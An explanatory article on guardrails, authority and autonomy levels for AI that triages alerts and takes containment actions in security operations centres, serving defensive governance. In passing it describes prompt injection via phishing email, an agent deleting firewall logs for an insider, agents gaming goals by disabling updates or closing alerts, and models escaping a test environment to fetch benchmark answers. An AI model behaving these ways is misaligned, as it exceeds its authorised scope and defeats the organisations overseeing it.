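# Guardrails and operating rules for security operations centres that use AI to rank threats and start responses

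## What a security operations centre does and where AI makes decisions

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to those it finds. Some organisations staff their own SOC and others pay an outside firm to run it. Much of the daily work is reading alerts, which are notices from security tools that some activity may be malicious. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a research survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), reports that tier 1 analysts usually sort the alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate the serious ones, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for attackers the tools have missed. AI now does part of this work by ranking and closing alerts, collecting evidence and, in some SOCs, isolating a computer or disabling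 an account before anyone has looked at the alert.

SOCs automate because they have more alerts than people can read. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The SOC's nine-person team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, or about 2,700 per person even at the low end. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were part of a successful attack. Other SOCs will have different numbers, because this research centre has an unusually open network and the count excludes alerts from individual computers.

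Attackers also move quickly. In one intrusion at the same centre, the attacker downloaded files to the server two minutes after first connecting successfully. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's national cyber security agency, says in its guidance *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* that attackers now use AI to shorten the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it, but gives no figures for the speed-up.

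But wrong decisions cause harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes how badly configured response software can mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident, isolate the user or system, and disrupt services. Missing an attack can do far more harm. Yang and colleagues recount that security tools raised alerts before the data breach at the retailer Target, but the SOC failed to act on them.

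### The path of an alert

In the two-minute intrusion of November 2021, an attacker found a misconfigured database on one of the centre's servers at 03:42 and connected to it. At 03:44 the attacker downloaded three files, at least one of them malicious, and then used the server to scan at least 250 machines outside the centre. The network monitor raised an alert about the scan. Analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, confirmed the malicious download, and in December shut the server down for forensic work. AI can make a decision at four points in a sequence like this.

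**Detecting.** Sensors record what happens on machines and networks, and software decides which records should raise an alert. Many organisations combine these records in a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity. A machine-learning model can instead flag activity that differs from the behaviour it has learned. Missed attacks are hard to notice because there is no alert to review. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against their alert data, four had raised no network alert that would have revealed them.

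**Ranking or closing.** Triage means deciding which alerts to close, which to investigate and in what order. The alert about the scan reached the SOC among tens of thousands of others. AI can put it near the top of the queue, group it with related alerts (the same server later made 1,069 login attempts and set off 1,069 alerts), or close it. Closing an alert is more serious than ranking it low, because a low-ranked alert stays in the queue, even if nobody reaches it. A closed alert may receive no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the attack behind it continues.

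**Investigating** an alert means finding out what it means by choosing which evidence to fetch and judging when there is enough. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI to do this inside a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. Their system looks up the suspicious outside address in threat-intelligence services. It then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted that address around the time of the alert, resolves the machine's network address to a device name, and looks up the device's owner. Each query depends on the result of the one before. The system drafts a report, which the analyst reads before deciding. Analysts reused the AI's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, so an error made during the investigation could easily end up in a decision that a person signs.

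**Responding.** Containment means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a computer, blocking an address or disabling an account. The Illinois centre had automated some containment by 2020 with a router that blocked addresses in real time for a subset of alerts. A mistake in containment can cut off an employee or take down a service within seconds, while a mistake at the three earlier points changes what the SOC knows or looks at. The autonomy level, meaning how independently the AI may carry out a given kind of action, therefore matters most for containment.

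### Playbook, score and agent

People use "AI" and "automation" loosely for three things that need different rules.

A playbook is a response procedure in which people specify every action in advance. Software for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) runs it step by step across the organisation's security tools. A typical step is to isolate the source of a specified event in the network when that event occurs (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025).

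A machine-learning score is a number that a model trained on past data assigns to a new alert. The SOC sets a threshold, and alerts that score below it move to the bottom of the queue or are removed from it. Ndichu and colleagues describe the filtering version as a function that takes an alert's features and returns either pass or suppress. The model may be hard to explain, but it can only return one of those two answers and cannot retrieve another log when a case looks odd.

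An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own next steps and acts through tools. Given a loosely worded goal, it might run a search, read the result, and use it to choose the next search or an action. Tsegai and colleagues note that earlier automated systems could also take context into account, but that these systems followed a fixed procedure for doing so and did not decide what further information to gather.

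These categories overlap in practice. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which language models select some of the actions inside a pipeline that the researchers defined. A single product can also use a score to open a case, an agent to investigate it and a playbook to isolate the machine. Asking which kind of automation makes a particular decision is more useful than asking whether a product "has AI".

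Security systems have long acted on their own, as Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, told IT-Online. Firewalls, for example, block traffic without human approval. This raises the question of why a SOC with good rules for its playbooks cannot simply apply them to an AI agent.

An AI agent is harder to approve than a playbook. A reviewer can read a playbook from beginning to end, test each branch, and know which actions will follow from which event. With an agent, the reviewer can read the instructions and the list of tools, but the sequence of actions is determined only during the run. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a hypothetical case. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates.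 A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, whereas a patching playbook would have had no step for deleting logs.

A related problem arises when software checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up. The agent may still be using those permissions much later, in circumstances that nobody considered when granting them. The same guidance recommends against relying on one-off checks.

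A playbook compares an email's sender or attachment with fixed conditions, so no sentence in the email can add a step to the procedure. An agent uses the same language model to read the email and to interpret its own instructions. An attacker can therefore try prompt injection, which means placing text in data so that the AI treats it as an instruction. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

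In July 2026 it became clear that a list of expected steps is a poor description of what a capable agent may do. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI gave several of its models a benchmark of cyber capability. To get the solutions, the models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and the models were not doing SOC work, so the test does not provide an error rate for defensive agents.

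Finding the cause of a failure also gets harder with agents. A field technology chief at Splunk argued in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that scripted automation usually fails because of a misfiring rule, a wrong setting or a missing data source, whereas approving an agent means delegating judgement. This is a vendor's account, since Splunk sells SOC software, but it fits the agencies' warning that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. Existing rules on permissions, testing and software changes still apply to agents, but they need additions to cover steps that nobody has written down.

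### Precision and recall: the 10,000-alert example

Any rule about AI in a SOC depends on how often the AI judges harmless activity malicious (a false positive) and how often it judges an attack harmless (a false negative). Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that the AI flags.

In this example with invented numbers, a company receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from real attacks. Its AI catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts. The results for an average day are below.

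| | AI flags | AI closes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From real attacks | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

Recall is 99%. Precision is 9.9 divided by 109.8, or about 9%. Roughly ten of the 110 flagged alerts are real and a hundred are not, even though the AI judges 99% of all alerts correctly. (An AI that closed every alert without looking would be right 99.9% of the time and would catch nothing.)

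Precision is low because of the base rate, the share of real attacks among everything the AI examines. Harmless alerts outnumber malicious ones by so much that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces more flags than correctly catching 99% of the attacks. Catching every attack would barely help, leaving precision at about 9%. Wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless alerts, instead of 1%, would raise it to about 50%.

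Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how the rarity of intrusions affects the reliability of alarms. He assumed a small installation producing a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected staff to stop caring about the alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) re-examined the argument and concluded that it still held.

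The invented company's figures are, if anything, optimistic. If only about one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, the rate that Yang and colleagues measured, the same AI would have a precision of about 1%. Tests can make an AI look more precise than it would be in practice, because they can contain a much larger share of attacks. In the benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues, 225 of 1,247 alerts (18%) came from attacks, and on that mix the same AI would reach a precision of about 96%. The invented AI's 99% recall is also optimistic. The five common agent designs in that benchmark missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, although a design that the researchers built in response missed 3.1%.

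Real alerts are also harder to label than the example suggests. In the Illinois data, at least 27% were attack attempts that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that practitioners attributed most of what they called false positives to benign triggers. The invented company has no failed attempts, which keeps the sums simple, but a real SOC must decide whether to count them as attacks. In the Illinois data, doing so raises the base rate from 0.01% to more than a quarter. A precision figure therefore means very little unless the SOC states how it counts failed attempts.

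The 99% recall at triage applies only to attacks that raised an alert. But one attack may raise many alerts, so it can still be caught after the AI wrongly closes one of them, provided the AI does not make the same mistake on all the others.

Whether 9% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the 110 flagged alerts. If analysts read them, the AI has cut their queue from 10,000 to 110, but it wrongly closes about one attack alert every ten days. If the same model, with the same error rate, isolates a computer for each flagged alert, it interrupts about a hundred innocent users or systems a day.

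### Guardrails and operating principles

A SOC can limit such damage with guardrails and operating principles. A guardrail is an enforced limit on what the AI may decide or do. An operating principle is a stated rule that people follow when they grant, use or review the AI's authority.

The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied had both a guardrail and an operating principle. The guardrail limited the AI to a fixed set of functions that could read data but not change it, so a run that went wrong could only waste an investigation, whatever the language model produced. The researchers also told analysts to treat the AI's output as decision support rather than an authoritative judgement, an operating principle that works only as far as analysts follow it.

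If a rule exists only as an instruction in the agent's prompt, nothing outside the model stops the agent from breaking it, so the rule is not a guardrail. In IT-Online, Slankamenac gives the example of a prompt that tells the agent not to disable a privileged account without approval. He said the agent will probably comply, but if the matter is important, it should not have permission to disable the account at all unless the workflow includes an approval step.

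Many guardrails begin as principles. Managers decide which business processes must keep running, and engineers then withhold the permissions an agent would need to interrupt them. Software cannot fully enforce some principles. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to verify AI output against evidence before acting on it. Software can block an action until an analyst clicks "approve", but it cannot make the analyst read the evidence first.

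## Who authorises the AI and who answers for it

An engineer who connects an AI agent to the company's identity system with an administrator's credentials gives it the power to disable any account, even if the project plan covers only investigating alerts. To avoid giving an AI power by accident, an organisation has to decide beforehand who may grant it permissions, whom they must consult and who answers for the result.

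No one person knows enough to authorise the AI on their own. A detection engineer, who writes and tunes the logic that raises alerts, knows roughly how often the AI is wrong but may not know that the warehouse stops when a certain server goes offline. The warehouse manager knows this but is probably unfamiliar with false positives.

### The chain of authority

The table shows one sensible way to divide the work for an AI that disables user accounts. The limits in it are invented. Job titles vary, and in a small company one person may hold several of these roles.

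| Role | Decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership | How much risk the organisation accepts | At most five wrongful lockouts a week |
| Security leader | The policy on what the AI may do | Ordinary staff accounts only |
| System owners | What the AI may not interrupt | The accounts that run payroll and the warehouse |
| Detection engineers | The rules, thresholds, prompts and playbooks | The evidence the AI needs before it acts |
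| Analysts | Whether individual results are right | Reversing a wrongful lockout and reporting it |
| Legal and privacy staff | The outer limits | Which employee data the AI may read |

Leaders have to state the risk they accept in terms an engineer can measure. An engineer can test a system against "at most five wrongful lockouts a week", but "avoid undue disruption" is too vague to test. If the invented company with 10,000 alerts a day disabled an account for every flagged alert, it would reach that weekly limit in little over an hour. Leaders also need to limit missed attacks, because otherwise the engineer can meet the lockout limit by raising the threshold until the AI hardly ever acts.

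Such limits belong with the organisation's other risk decisions. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft of general guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends recording technology risks in registers and using them to build the risk profile of the whole enterprise. Directors would then see the risk of wrongful lockouts beside the financial and legal risks.

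System owners have a reason to exempt too much from automatic responses, since an outage hurts them directly and a breach elsewhere may not. But if an attacker takes over an exempt account, the AI will not respond automatically. When the security leader and a system owner cannot agree on an exemption, somebody senior to both has to decide.

Who answers for a mistake is less obvious. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate advises that accountability stay with "the human cyber defender". The guidance is for defenders "such as Chief Information Security Officers and senior security leaders", so the term appears to cover more than the analyst on shift. It would be unfair to hold analysts responsible for actions that took effect before they could see them, and doing so would not prevent the next mistake. A fairer rule would make the leader who approved the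 permission answerable for whether it was reasonable, and analysts answerable for decisions they had the time and information to make.

### How a new permission passes through the chain

Suppose an agent can only recommend that an analyst disable an account, and the SOC wants the agent itself to disable any employee account it classifies as taken over by an attacker.

The process starts when the SOC manager writes a request setting out the action, the accounts it may affect, the evidence the agent must have, how to undo the action and what the SOC would gain. Here the gain is time, because at night an analyst may take twenty minutes to reach such an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise wants organisations to document each AI use case and align it with their business objectives and risk tolerance. The request should also explain why a playbook would not be enough. If the SOC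 can write the conditions as fixed rules, a playbook can do the job and is easier to approve. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Directorate and its partner agencies, advises considering such alternatives, and also whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

The next step is a risk assessment. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. An administrator can re-enable an account in seconds, but the harm may be permanent if, for example, a salesperson is locked out on the day of a tender and loses the contract. The assessors also have to consider how an attacker could use the permission. An attacker who learned what makes the agent disable an account could try to get the security team's own accounts disabled during an attack. In this example, the assessment narrows the request to ordinary staff accounts at night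 and excludes the accounts that system owners have listed.

The security leader, or another named person who did not make the request, then approves or refuses it. Whoever approves it also accepts the remaining risk, so the record should state the expected number of wrongful lockouts. If that number exceeds leadership's limit, the request has to go to leadership. The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. An agent that could classify its own actions as low-impact could exempt them from review.

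After approval, the permission goes through change control, the process by which an organisation reviews and records changes to its live systems. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using existing processes for risk acceptance, change management and incident response. For an agent, the organisation also has to count a new model version, a reworded prompt, an extra tool or a lower threshold as a change, because each can alter what the agent does while the written permission stays the same. The approval should therefore name the configuration it covers, and any material change to that configuration should trigger a new review.

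Finally, the permission should expire. The agencies recommend limiting access rights to the resources, operations and timeframes that a task needs. They also recommend expiry timers and a recorded chain of grants when one agent delegates authority to another. The same reasoning supports an end date on the agent's own permission. With a six-month limit, for example, the agent loses the power to disable accounts unless the approver reviews its record and renews the permission. Without an end date, a forgotten permission lasts indefinitely. The SOC loses a defence when the permission expires, so it needs a warning early enough to renew it or put more analysts on the night shift.

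This process may take weeks, but a fast-spreading attack can require wider powers within minutes. An organisation can prepare by approving emergency permissions in advance, naming who may switch them on and setting the permissions to expire after a few hours.

### The six agencies' five kinds of risk

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is general guidance that six agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Most of its examples come from ordinary business. It groups the risks of agents under five headings, all of which matter to a SOC.

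Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. These actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs, which delays discovery. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, because someone without authority gets a trusted party to act for them. A containment agent would be particularly useful to an attacker because it can lock people out.

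Design and configuration risks include weak separation between systems and reliance on old permission checks. For example, if a customer-support agent uses a badly vetted scheduling component, an attacker who compromises that component can reach account-management functions through the agent, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. The agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. In a SOC, an agent told to shorten the alert queue could do so just by closing alerts. Whoever sets the agent's goal is therefore making a security decision, even if it looks like a productivity decision.

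Structural risks come from the connections between agents. In the agencies' example, a small fault makes agents hand the same vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. A SOC could have the same problem if its investigation agent treats the triage agent's conclusion as evidence.

The last heading, accountability, is the most relevant to the chain of authority. When several agents plan, retrieve information and act on a task such as approving a payment, investigators may be unable to tell which agent caused an error. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. If every permission has a named owner from the start, the organisation knows who must answer for a wrong action even before engineers find the cause.

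### Low-risk tasks only, or playbooks at machine speed

The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But in its own guidance for defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate, one of the six, foresees AI running several response playbooks "at machine speed" across concurrent incidents, while people retain oversight of high-impact decisions. A SOC manager who wants automated containment and a cautious auditor who opposes it can therefore each cite official guidance.

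The joint guidance and the Directorate's advice to defenders conflict less than they first appear to, because they differ in scope. The joint guidance is mainly about agents built on language models. The Directorate's advice covers a wider range, including AI features in existing security tools, and the machine-speed passage concerns playbooks. An AI that can only choose among tested playbooks may choose the wrong one or apply it to the wrong machine, but it cannot create new ones.

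The agencies probably mean that agents may act alone only on low-risk tasks, not that agents may do only low-risk work. Elsewhere in the joint guidance, they recommend that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and approval by a person, which would be pointless if agents never took part in such actions. This reading also fits their advice to stop agents assigned to low-risk tasks from moving into riskier activities by themselves.

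The word "non-sensitive" is harder to apply to SOC work, because security logs can reveal where employees were when they logged in and which machines have known weaknesses. Read literally, the advice would rule out even the university SOC's read-only investigation tool. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that many defensive uses of AI involve sensitive operational information, and asks for minimal access, limited data exposure and records that people can audit. This position is more workable for a SOC, but an organisation that adopts it should record why it departed from the joint advice.

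The guidance for defenders is also ambiguous about when a person must approve an action. The Directorate asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", but allows autonomous actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Isolating one laptop fits both descriptions. On a strict reading, a person must approve each isolation before it happens, but on a looser one, the person who preapproved that type of action has already given the approval. The looser reading fits the word "preapproved" better, but it relies heavily on the original decision, because a person might not look at the individual case until afterwards.

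The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. In a procurement office, an agent that waits for approval mostly just slows the work, but in a SOC the delay can also give an attacker more time. In the Illinois intrusion, two minutes were enough to download malicious files. A SOC therefore has to weigh the security risk of waiting against the security risk of acting without approval. The case for letting AI act alone is strongest for tested, reversible playbooks on systems whose owners have agreed to them, and weakest for an agent that composes its own containment steps. Neither document contains measurements of how often automated containment goes wrong, so each SOC has to find that out for itself.

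### NIST's draft profile

NIST is developing guidance that treats defensive AI as a separate category. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) add advice on AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of 106 outcomes for a security programme. They rate every outcome from 1 (most urgent) to 3, separately for securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

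Megas and colleagues want organisations to identify the leaders who approve and oversee AI-driven defence actions, and to assign responsibility for actions such as automated blocking. A human should be responsible for whatever an AI system does. Their draft rates the outcomes on leadership accountability and on roles 1 for AI used in defence, but only 3 for securing AI systems. The draft doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that defensive AI can interrupt systems across the organisation. The ratings are rough, since the researchers call the exercise subjective.

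Megas and colleagues advise that an organisation's rules should balance guardrails, transparency and human validation, and that people should review results for false positives and false negatives before making risk decisions. They do not specify how senior the approving leader should be or which actions need that leader's approval. For oversight, they suggest measuring precision, recall and the rate at which people override the AI. A low override rate can mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking it, so it needs to be read alongside precision and recall.

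The draft also gives a 1 to including "positive risks", meaning opportunities, in discussions of defensive AI. A SOC's assessment should therefore count the attacks that faster containment might stop as well as the outages it might cause, because a committee that looks only at outages will find it easy to refuse every request.

NIST published the draft by Megas and colleagues on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It reports that participants at its January workshop raised governance challenges, the need for consistent AI terms and the stability of the profile over time. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but the December 2025 text still appears to be the latest version. Organisations can use its ideas on roles now, though the details are likely to change.

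The profile is not binding, but Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable security. This prediction is based on a preliminary draft, but it gives organisations another reason to record who approved what.

### When a vendor or service provider runs the AI

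Many organisations buy AI as part of a security product or pay a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs some or all of their SOC. The chain of authority then runs through two or more companies. The customer's leaders still decide what risk to accept, and its system owners still know what must keep running, but the vendor or provider owns the detection logic and may also employ the analysts.

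Suppose a manufacturer hires a provider whose agent uses a third company's model. One night the agent isolates a server because of a false positive, and production stops for six hours. The week before, one of the provider's engineers had lowered a threshold for all customers, and the manufacturer had never told the provider which servers its production line depends on. All three companies may have contributed to the outage, and a contract that only requires the provider to "respond to threats" does not settle who pays for it or who has to fix what.

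The Australian Signals Directorate offers defenders two lists of questions for vendors, one of which includes who is accountable when the AI makes an error and how the vendor finds, investigates and corrects errors. Several of the others would have helped the manufacturer:

- What technical controls define where the AI cannot operate?
- How does the AI fit into the customer's change management?
- Which outside models, services and data does it depend on?
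- Can the vendor reconstruct the AI's inputs, decisions and outputs after an incident?
- Can the customer restrict or disable the AI if its risk tolerance changes?

The first would have exposed the missing list of critical servers, and the second would have shown whether the provider could change a threshold without telling anyone. The last matters most during an outage, because a customer that can turn off automatic containment while keeping detection does not have to choose between another stoppage and no protection.

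The Directorate also wants customers to ask what data the vendor keeps or uses to retrain its models, which countries it processes the data in, and whether they could move their detections and workflows to another supplier. It suggests asking which AI features are ready for production and which are only planned.

A vendor's answers are only claims until the customer has tested them or written them into the contract. The Directorate warns that vendor claims and demonstrations are not enough to show that a tool will work in a real environment. It advises customers to define their security expectations, including how suppliers report incidents. For a managed SOC, the contract could also require the provider to give notice before changing a model or threshold, and to hand over logs by a set deadline after a wrongful action.

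A provider that is blamed for a missed breach but does not pay for a stopped production line has a reason to isolate machines too readily. The customer can correct for this by making the provider share the cost of wrongful containment, or by keeping the approval of high-impact actions for itself. Keeping approval works only if the customer has someone available at all hours who knows enough to decide. Otherwise, the attacker has more time to act while the request waits.

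Customers have no settled official division of responsibility to copy. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on incidents involving AI, which US government documents now call "super intelligence" or SI. Participants wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, still listed clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, customers and providers have to agree on the division themselves, preferably before the AI first isolates a system by mistake.

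## How much the AI may do alone, action by action

After approving an AI for its SOC, an organisation needs to decide how independently the AI may perform each kind of action, because a single autonomy level for the whole product rarely works. For example, an agent that removes phishing mail searches mailboxes, hides suspicious messages, warns the recipients and permanently deletes the messages. An analyst who had to approve every step would spend the day approving searches, but an agent that could take every step alone might permanently delete a signed contract. It makes more sense to let the agent search alone but ask before deleting.

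Some schemes nevertheless give each system a single level. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts systems into four scopes, starting with read-only systems that follow fixed paths after a person starts them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, sets a system's level by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. By that definition, an agent that chooses its own diagnostic queries has no more authority than a simpler one if both can only read data. These schemes help an organisation find its riskiest systems, but they are too coarse for granting permissions. An agent that can isolate one test machine may get the same level as one that can isolate any server.

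An agent's autonomy level should not rise just because the agent gets better. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from how much autonomy it is allowed, which depends on how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume. If a vendor installs a stronger model, the agent's permissions should stay the same.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist known for the malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, turned this idea into a form that a SOC can fill in. His Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), introduced in an article for the training organisation SANS, has one row for each security workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. It uses five levels of autonomy, adapted from those for self-driving cars.

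| Level | Name | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| L1 | Advisory | Recommends and drafts | Carries out every action |
| L2 | Supervised | Acts after approval | Approves each action beforehand |
| L3 | Conditional | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions |
| L4 | Independent | Acts alone | Audits afterwards |

Many people call L2 "human in the loop". L3 is close to "human on the loop", provided the person can also interrupt or reverse the action. Zeltser considers the step from L2 to L3 the biggest increase in authority, because L3 is the first level at which the AI acts without a person approving each action.

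Zeltser sets a level separately for five classes of action, which differ in what a mistake costs and whether anyone can undo it:

- **Read:** a wrong query changes nothing, but it may expose sensitive data.
- **Write:** a wrong change, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account, is recoverable at a price.
- **Send:** nobody can unsend a message to someone outside the team.
- **Spend:** an agent can use up a budget before anyone looks.
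- **Delete:** the loss may be permanent, or the organisation may need a backup to repair it.

Each row records five decisions: the autonomy levels, the person who answers for the AI's actions, the gate (where a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action), the residual risk with its safeguard, and what will reopen the decision, including an expiry date. The two completed rows below are shown as columns to fit the page. Their limits are invented, except for the trigger of two legitimate messages in a quarter, which is Zeltser's example.

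| Decision | Removing phishing mail | Isolating a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: read | L4: search mailboxes for copies of a reported message | L4: read the laptop's activity and login records |
| Autonomy: write | L3: move up to 50 matching messages to a quarantine that keeps them for 30 days | L3: isolate an ordinary staff laptop if two independent signs point to an attack; L2 for exempt laptops |
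| Autonomy: send | L1: draft a warning for an analyst to send | L1: draft a notice to the user for an analyst to send |
| Autonomy: spend | L0 | L0 |
| Autonomy: delete | L2: purge messages after approval | L2: end a running process after approval |
| Accountable person | Email security manager | Head of the SOC |
| Gate | An analyst approves larger removals and all purges, and can restore any message | An analyst reviews each isolation within 15 minutes and can release the laptop |
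| Residual risk | A legitimate message stays hidden past a deadline; recipients can check a list of their quarantined mail | An employee cannot work for a while; the help desk lends spare laptops |
| Reevaluation trigger | Two legitimate messages removed in a quarter, or a new model version; expires 30 June 2027 | More than five wrongful isolations in a week, or a new model version; expires 30 June 2027 |

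L3 is reasonable for phishing mail because an administrator can restore a quarantined message, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. If the agent could only delete messages, a person would have to approve every removal. Switching to a reversible action is often easier than making the AI more accurate.

The five classes are too broad to use on their own. Isolating a trainee's laptop and isolating the server that takes customers' payments are both "write" actions, so each row has to list the machines it covers. The software also has to support these distinctions. Microsoft's Outlook has a separate permission for sending mail, but some of Gmail's permissions combine sending with reading. An engineer who picks a combined permission may accidentally let the phishing agent send mail.

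Zeltser advises choosing a level by weighing how many systems, users or processes a mistake can affect (its blast radius) against how fast someone can reverse it. This is sensible, but a SOC manager still has to decide what counts as fast enough.

### Mohsin and colleagues' levels and their simulated SOC

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapted the driving levels to SOC work before Zeltser did. It also uses levels 0 to 4, but defines some of them differently. Under Zeltser's L2, a person approves every action. In the paper's Level 2 example, response software starts isolating machines as soon as it detects malware, and waits for an analyst only if the target is a critical server or a privileged account. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses Level 1 for an AI that acts after a person approves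 each action. A contract that promises "Level 2 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it also specifies who approves which actions.

Mohsin and colleagues calculate autonomy from the complexity of the task, its risk and the analysts' trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of the AI's explainability, past performance and certainty. In the researchers' scheme, a result of about 0.4 to 0.6 means Level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 means Level 3 and 0.9 to 1 means Level 4.

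The formula allows an AI to take dangerous actions alone if analysts trust it enough. Suppose that stopping a payment server has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.9, and that both weights are 0.5. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.675, which falls between Levels 2 and 3. With trust at 0.9, it is 0.935, so the AI may stop the server alone. With trust at 1, autonomy is always 1, however high the risk. But a wrongful stop does the same damage however much the analysts trust the AI. The idea that a good record can justify more autonomy is reasonable, but a SOC should not use this formula to set permissions.

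To illustrate the framework, the researchers built a simulated SOC for a port, with 55 virtual machines and three attack scenarios. Attackers tried to falsify readings from depth sensors in the shipping channel, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt an autonomous train. Each of the project's exercises had four attackers and ten defenders. The defenders worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on an OpenAI language model, which triaged alerts, investigated incidents and proposed responses. At first, analysts checked everything it produced. As they came to trust it, they let it handle routine classifications and some low-risk responses under supervision.

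The share of false positives reportedly fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and mean time to respond from eight hours to 90 minutes. The simulation shows that a language model can work with a SOC's usual tools, and that analysts will give it more freedom after watching it work.

The CyberAlly study is much weaker evidence on how much freedom is safe. Mohsin and colleagues call misclassifications "rare" and mention that analysts reversed unintended blocks, but they give no error rate for the AI's actions. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of practice, since the analysts were learning to phrase their requests while the team tuned the alert thresholds. CyberAlly had trained on two years of simulated incidents and on data from five exercises in the same project, an advantage it would lack at an unfamiliar company. Mistakes also had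 little consequence in the exercise. In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers before suggesting a wider inspection, which could stop a train in a real port. The researchers say that real deployments will differ in infrastructure, workflows and data quality.

### When acting at once is cheaper than waiting

A SOC can choose between acting and waiting by comparing the average loss expected from each. Let p be the probability that an alert comes from a real attack, C the loss from acting wrongly, and L (distinct from the numbered levels) the extra loss if a real attack continues while the AI waits for a person.

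If the AI acts at once, it causes a loss of C whenever the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it waits, a false alert does no harm because the person refuses the action, but a real attack costs an extra L. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p × L. Costs that arise either way, such as the disruption from isolating a laptop that really is infected, cancel out. Acting at once is cheaper when

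(1 − p) × C < p × L

Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + L), and so

p > C / (C + L)

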